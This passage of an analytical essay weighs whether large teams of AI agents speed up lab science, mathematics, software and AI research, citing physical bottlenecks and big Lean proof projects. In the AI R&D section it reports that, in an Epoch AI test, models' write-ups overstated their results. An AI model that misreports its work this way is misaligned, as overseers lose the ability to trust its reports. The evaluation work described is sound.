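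Most plates had to incubate for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. If each of the six rounds had needed just one 20-hour incubation, the unavoidable waiting would have totalled five days out of six months. Much of the remaining time went on physical work, because the laboratory processed only about three plates a day and people had to find new ingredients and improve the old ones. Running more copies of GPT-5 would probably have saved little time. It also isn't clear that more thinking would have produced better recipes. In the first three rounds, another model scored the designs in the role of a senior scientist, but some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without any scoring.

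OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the result covers one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard test clearly showed only six.

### A furnace with a leak

Google's Co-Scientist is a team of agents built on Gemini. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a version in which a scientist sets the goal and the agents propose hypotheses that people can test. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) reports the results of Google connecting Co-Scientist to a furnace that grows thin crystals from hot gases.

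Recipes for such furnaces are hard to copy. 机器之心's *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026), a Chinese press account of the experiment, reports that a slight change in the chamber or gas flow can produce completely different crystals, so researchers often spend weeks or months adjusting a published recipe. But when the researchers in this work described their furnace to Gemini 3 Deep Think, it produced recipes within minutes, and three semiconductors grew in single layers on the first attempt. The laboratory had never grown two of the three in that furnace. Each run took about an hour, and at least five repeat runs confirmed the results. Some of what looks like tacit skill may just be information that nobody had written down for that machine.

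The researchers' next, harder task was to find a safer way to make an MXene, a layered material whose usual recipes involve dangerous chemicals. Co-Scientist produced 272 proposals, and the researchers chose some of the highest-ranked and refined them through 25 rounds of experiments. They made a layered crystal that closely resembles the MXene, although they haven't confirmed its atomic structure.

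At first, only 11.5% of attempts to repeat the result worked, mainly because oxygen was leaking into the furnace through bad seals. After the researchers cleaned the tube, replaced the seals and improved their maintenance, the success rate rose to 68%. A thousand more copies of an agent could not have learned about this leak by reading everything published about MXenes.

Software can catch some physical problems. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes another Google system, which controls a robot that moves small amounts of liquid. The system keeps a digital model of the workbench, including how much liquid is in each well and how many pipette tips remain, and checks each plan for collisions and empty containers before the robot moves. In one case, the agents identified a molecule that seemed better, but a control experiment showed that it didn't really recognise its target. They changed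 their design rules and got better results in the next round. Google calls the system a research prototype, and people still review the designs and supervise the robot.

Anthropic is trying to get more of the unwritten knowledge into a form that agents can use. Its Model Hardware Standard, which it released to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026, gives each instrument a file describing its capabilities and safety limits. An agent can interview the instrument's users to add details they had never written down. With this system, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a type of drug-dose experiment about three times faster than before. But when protein samples visibly foamed in their tubes at the biotech company Genentech, Anthropic's Claude mistook the resulting errors for software bugs until the researchers explained.

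### When the laboratory runs all night

Robots can gather observations much faster than people can. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixes, bakes and scans new materials overnight. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the lab now works at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. But if a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops until a graduate student wakes up, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem.

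Faster experiments don't always produce knowledge faster. According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), the A-Lab's robots made 36 target compounds in 17 days. Sisson adds that outside researchers questioned whether the materials in the lab's 2023 paper were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and that the paper later needed a correction. The argument over what the robots had made lasted far longer than the experiments.

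*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that projects like these show agents carrying out part of the research cycle with equipment that people have prepared and a goal that people have chosen. They don't show a general scientist that can work unattended. That seems right for now, but this limitation matters less for throughput than it might seem, because a company that wanted cheaper proteins would be willing to choose the goal itself.

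### Time that thinking can't shorten

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks. Physical steps that nobody can speed up, such as growing cells, take 30 of them, and people spend the other 70 reading, planning and analysing. If agents do the reading, planning and analysing ten times faster, that work takes 7 weeks and the whole project takes 37, making it about 2.7 times as fast. Even if they do it instantly, the project still takes 30 weeks, which is about 3.3 times as fast.

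In general, if a fraction *f* of the time is fixed and the rest goes *s* times faster, the project speeds up by:

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

| Share of time in fixed physical steps | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 60% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
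| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Physical steps are a weak link like those in the growth models, except that the scarce resource is time. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where checking an answer costs almost nothing. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that the time needed for physical steps is fixed. An agent with better research taste may need fewer experiments. If it halved the number of physical rounds in the example, the limit would rise from 3.3 to 6.7. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a self-driving laboratory that found a record-breaking catalyst in 5 weeks, compared with an estimated 60 for conventional work. If that estimate is right, steps that can't be shortened took up at most about 8% of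 the conventional schedule. But nobody ran the conventional search to check the estimate, and the laboratory's method relied on human experts who could correct the model.

The limit also applies to each project separately, so a laboratory with enough incubators can run many at once. Inference Magazine estimates that running ten times as many biomedical experiments would take about 1.4 million people, based on the roughly 146,000 medical scientists in the United States, and that building new laboratories for them would typically take a year or two. The estimate assumes that people keep doing the work by hand and that their ideas don't improve. Ginkgo's and Berkeley's robots make the first assumption look too pessimistic, though someone would still have to build the robots.

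Medicine has the longest waits. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines after nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work and researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit, so better drugs would mean shorter trials. Inference Magazine is less hopeful, citing semaglutide, a weight-loss and diabetes drug that works very well. The first patent applications date from 2008, but its use took off only in the past few years.

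### Predicting results and rereading old ones

A good enough prediction can replace an experiment. Biologists used to find a protein's shape by growing crystals of it and firing X-rays at them, which was slow and often failed. Inference Magazine says that if it had been writing in 2014, it would probably have explained why robots couldn't easily take over this work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold then learned to predict the shapes without crystals. It could do so because scientists had already solved a very large number of structures by experiment, and most fields have no such collection.

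In a more modest example, Google's researchers showed Co-Scientist pictures of bacterial colonies grown with different amounts of a chemical and asked it to predict how they would look at amounts in between. On three of four measures, its predictions were not significantly different from the real colonies, though it made them too round. A laboratory could use such predictions to grow fewer colonies. But the predictions filled gaps between known results, and Google doesn't claim that they would work for a new genetic circuit.

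Agents can also learn from data that people collected and never fully used. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that combined information on yeast's genome and metabolism with earlier studies. One of the researchers said this was too much information for a person to analyse. The system proposed questions about yeast, recommended experiments to answer them and revised its ideas based on the results. In an example from Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs* (2026), Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia. Cancer specialists chose which to test, and experiments on cells supported the predictions, though much more testing would be needed to show that the drugs help patients.

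This is the best case for large numbers of copies, because a thousand of them can read a thousand neglected data sets at once. It doesn't contradict Bara, since the evidence was already in the data. Nobody knows how much is left to find. Much of what happened in past laboratories is lost. Inference Magazine notes that biologists rarely publish failed experiments, have no standard way of describing their methods, and record only a small fraction of what they could.

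### Physical work and the robots that could do it

The share of American jobs that need a body is likely to be between 39% and 63%. The lower figure comes from subtracting the estimated 100 million knowledge workers from the American labour force, which leaves 64 million people in jobs such as building, cleaning, cooking and driving. This is probably too low, because knowledge workers include surgeons and laboratory scientists. The higher figure comes from the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, who estimated in 2020 that people could do only 37% of American jobs entirely from home. This is probably too high, because it counts a job as needing a body even if most of the work happens at a desk.

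There are far fewer robots than agents. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024, roughly a sixth of the number of agents the world's AI chips could run at once in mid-2026. The number of robots had grown by 9% in a year, whereas AI computing power has been growing more than threefold a year. Most factory robots also repeat a few movements in one place, so even a more capable agent can't use them for jobs like fixing a roof.

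Software for robots is improving quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude could help its employees operate a robot dog. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second test, of what Claude could do alone. The technology site Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Claude Opus 4.7 programmed the robot about 20 times faster than the human teams had. Less than a year earlier, Opus 4.1 hadn't managed to connect to it. But Opus 4.7 struggled with delicate movements, such as nudging an object back to where it had started.

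Inference Magazine attributes slow progress in robotics to a shortage of data. Language models could learn from the internet, but there is no comparable record of how hands and arms move. Better simulations might supply some of the missing data, and robots will produce more as they work. Having many copies could help a great deal here, once enough robots have been built for them to control. A million robots working in different kitchens would make different mistakes, and a developer could train the next model on all of them.

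## Large agent teams at work in mathematics, software and AI research

A team of agents working on mathematics or software doesn't have to wait for a furnace to heat up or a patient to recover. Mathematical results are also easier to check, because the agents can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. These are some of the largest projects, and Lean verified the proofs in all four:

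| Project | Agents | Time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean version | Chose the problems, moved agents between them and pooled the groups' ideas |
| Anthropic's first formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens | 11 days | One researcher occasionally set priorities |
| Anthropic's second formal proof of the same theorem | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | Supplied 60 statements to prove and 47 finished lemmas |
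| Axiom's classification of finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In the agents' solution, a whirlpool spirals inwards, getting thinner and faster.

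On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. They had heard rumours that somebody had solved two of them. The agents used a new model that was still in training. They could run code and read a saved copy of the internet, and they exchanged messages within their own group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

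Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, who made several important decisions. They had also given the agents easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and later switched them to a version of the model with more training.

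They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while, they used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way. Derex and Boyd's most successful medicine-makers were organised similarly, in small groups that only occasionally exchanged ideas.

Multiplying 10,000 agents by 88 hours probably overstates the work. The 88 hours began with the first launch, and OpenAI concentrated its agents on Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result, so the full team may have worked for less than half that time. The agents' output of 130 billion tokens is a better guide. If they used as many tokens per hour of human work as Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5 on software tasks, they did the equivalent of 65 to 650 years of full-time work. The conversion is very rough, since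 proving theorems isn't much like fixing software.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, where messages used up much of the teams' budget, a whole attempt averaged only 4,800 tokens. Those tests are therefore weak evidence about a team with a budget this large.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

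Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI acted on rumours of a method he had developed with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen their work but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If their ideas did reach the agents, the proof is weaker evidence of what a large team of agents can discover by itself.

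### Turning known proofs into code

In the other three projects, the agents had to formalise theorems that people had already proved, which means rewriting the proofs in Lean with every step spelled out. This mainly tests throughput, although it still takes a lot of mathematics because published proofs skip steps that experts find obvious.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected a formal version to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of Claude wrote one in August 2026. The copies proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of the main library of formal mathematics.

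Their early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic's Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. It maps which smaller results each theorem depends on and stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so one agent can build on a smaller result while another is still proving it. Prove2Me is a good example of what Trammell calls parallelisation technology, since the agents could not use their numbers well without it.

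Lean can't check whether a theorem's statement matches what its author meant, so a valid proof might prove the wrong thing. For Fermat's theorem, a separate program confirmed that the agents' statement matched the one in the main Lean library.

In the second project, Zhang and colleagues had 1,000 agents formalise the theorem again without Prove2Me. They told one agent to lead and divide the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes in a database. Nobody steered the team during the run, but the leader received 19 automatic reminders of how much time was left. Each agent had its own virtual machine. In earlier trials on one shared machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to be stopped or restarted because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

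The second team finished about nine times faster than the first, but its size explains only part of this. The first team wrote about 6 billion tokens in 11 days, or 23 million an hour. The second wrote a third as many in 28.7 hours, or 70 million an hour. So a threefold gain came from needing fewer tokens and another from writing them faster.

The second team needed fewer tokens partly because it had a newer model and 47 finished lemmas (smaller results used in the proof) from the first project. It had 10 to 40 times as many agents but wrote only three times as fast, so each agent must have written far less per hour. Perhaps many were waiting for the leader or for Lean.

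The AI mathematics company Axiom took on a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of a large family of symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The agents found 34 noteworthy problems and many small slips in the published record, and the project also produced a new result in group theory.

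People contributed more to this project than to the Fermat proofs. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. These contributors gave the agents an initial plan of the proof. Dividing the result by "dozens of agents" to estimate output per agent would therefore leave out the human contributors' work.

FormaTheoria, a Chinese-led project, had already formalised four major theorems from the same classification. China Science Daily (2026) reports that running independent tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times as fast as running them one after another. This is closer to a controlled comparison than anything in the larger projects, because it compares two ways of running the same system.

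FormaTheoria's records also indicate how far such work can be split among agents. One of its proofs contains 30,298 definitions and results, and the longest chain in which each item depends on the one before has 458 levels. If every item took equally long and had to wait for the items it depends on, unlimited agents could finish the proof at most 66 times as fast as one agent (30,298 / 458). Separating statements from proofs, as Prove2Me does, would raise this limit, because agents could work on several levels at once.

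### More agents or better models?

OpenAI ran groups of different sizes on the Millennium problems but published sizes only for the two groups that succeeded. The Euler result shows that 100 agents, a hundredth of the number used on Navier–Stokes, could solve a well-known open problem. It doesn't show whether 100 agents could have solved Navier–Stokes, which was harder, or whether 10,000 could have solved it without first seeing the Euler solution.

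Results by single agents are more informative. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most came from giving one prompt to one agent.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the release, which covers 372 open problems. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper estimates at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. That is far too little computing for a team of 10,000 agents. Yet the results cover 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics.

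A few results took more than the standard procedure. One proves part of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread out. OpenAI says this proof did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it used much more computing power. But a single agent can also use more computing power by thinking for longer, so the extra computing power wouldn't show that the problem needed a team.

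The timing also suggests that better models mattered more than the number of copies. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. AI companies already had the chips to run huge numbers of copies in 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone could deploy the equivalent of 7 million workers. If running more copies had been enough, the breakthroughs could have come a year earlier.

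Better models probably made most of the new problems solvable, while large teams probably sped up some of the work and perhaps made more problems solvable. Companies may not yet have known how to organise so many agents, and the failed attempts at Fermat's theorem support this, but poor organisation can't explain why single agents solved so few of these problems in 2025 and so many in 2026. To measure the teams' contribution, a company could test one model on the same unsolved problems with the same total number of tokens, split among 1, 100 or 10,000 agents.

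### Counting the failures

Companies usually publish their successes, so it's hard to tell how often their agents fail. The October release is an exception. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372 (9%). It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those it tried. It had solved only special cases of another 27% of the 372.

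These results had also been checked less than the Fermat proofs. Of these, 42% came with complete Lean proofs, and four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider such withdrawals and repairs normal for new mathematics.

An earlier release shows why the number of failures matters. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had tried a hundred problems to get ten solutions, each solution would have cost up to $20,000, including the failed attempts.

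The Navier–Stokes project has a similar gap. OpenAI's agents wrote a further 170 billion tokens on other problems, including Euler, and did not solve any other Millennium problem. But OpenAI moved agents off those problems partway through, so this wasn't a fair test of whether the agents could solve them.

The October figures allow a rough comparison between agents working separately and agents concentrated on one problem. If failed attempts used as many tokens as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts together used between 4 and 80 billion tokens, less than the 130 billion OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes alone. The separate agents produced about 234 full solutions, while the large team produced one, to a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for 90 years. Working separately produced more solutions per token, but nobody has published results for a single agent working on Navier–Stokes with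 the large team's token budget.

### Code written by agents

According to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that a version of Claude that works through the chat program Slack was responsible for 65% of one team's product engineering pull requests by July.

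These figures show that agents write most of the code, but the amount of code is a poor measure of output. The second Fermat team reached the same result as the first nine times faster, with a proof a seventh as long. It wrote about 65,000 lines an hour compared with the first team's 49,000, so measured in lines it was only 1.3 times as productive.

Engineers at Anthropic also spend more of their time directing agents and reviewing their work. If writing code used to take 40% of the time to release a product, getting the code instantly would make releases at most 1.7 times as fast. The gain could be larger if agents also took over testing and planning, or smaller if reviewing 45 times as much code slowed releases down.

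Some of the benefit may come from projects that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions software migrations (moving a program to a new system or language) that the company's engineers would have found infeasible without the new models. Comparing how quickly people and agents do the same job would miss such projects. But the company's judgement of what was infeasible isn't strong evidence, especially since it sells the models.

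### AI research

Agents' share of AI research is smaller but has grown quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might overrate their own contribution.

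If 26% is also the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, Tadepalli's formula implies that an unlimited number of agents could raise a laboratory's research capacity at most 2.2-fold. The true share is probably higher, since Claude may be able to do some tasks that people still lead. If the share kept rising as fast as it did between February and August, the limit would soon be much higher.

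The OpenAI data that Naam cites suggest a much weaker effect so far. Tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments rose only 1.6-fold, so tokens per experiment rose about 78-fold. A shortage of chips may have limited the number of experiments, but the extra tokens may also have made the experiments better, which a count would not show.

Naam adds that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than he had expected from their coding test scores. He also notes that, according to Anthropic, more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. If ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, agents could be contributing a lot even though the pace is steady.

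Epoch AI tested research ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, which the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they knew of the method.

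This was close to the test Wolf proposed, which was whether a model could make a recent discovery it hadn't read about. It was a little easier, because Epoch AI told the models what kind of discovery to look for. The result is good evidence that these models couldn't solve this problem at that budget. It is weaker evidence about large teams, because OpenAI spent about a thousand times as much on Navier–Stokes.

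AI research is also harder to check than a formal proof. Lean can check a proof step with little computation, while testing a new training method requires training a model, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. A thousand agents could propose a thousand methods in an afternoon, but testing them would take far longer and need many more chips.

### Use and profit in the wider economy

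Most businesses don't have teams of agents, and many don't use AI at all. Census Bureau surveys reported by Fortune in December 2026 found that a quarter of American businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In the third quarter, Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

Effects on profit are harder to see. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. The figure doesn't show how large the effects were, and it relies on managers' judgements.

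Profit can also understate what AI contributes. If one accounting firm halves its costs with agents, its profit rises, but once its rivals do the same, competition pushes prices down and customers get most of the benefit. National productivity figures would include that benefit, yet Smith found nothing amazing in the American figures for 2026 either. So few people use AI every day that even a large gain for each of them would barely change the national average. If daily users became 20% more productive and nobody else changed, output per worker would rise by only about 3%.
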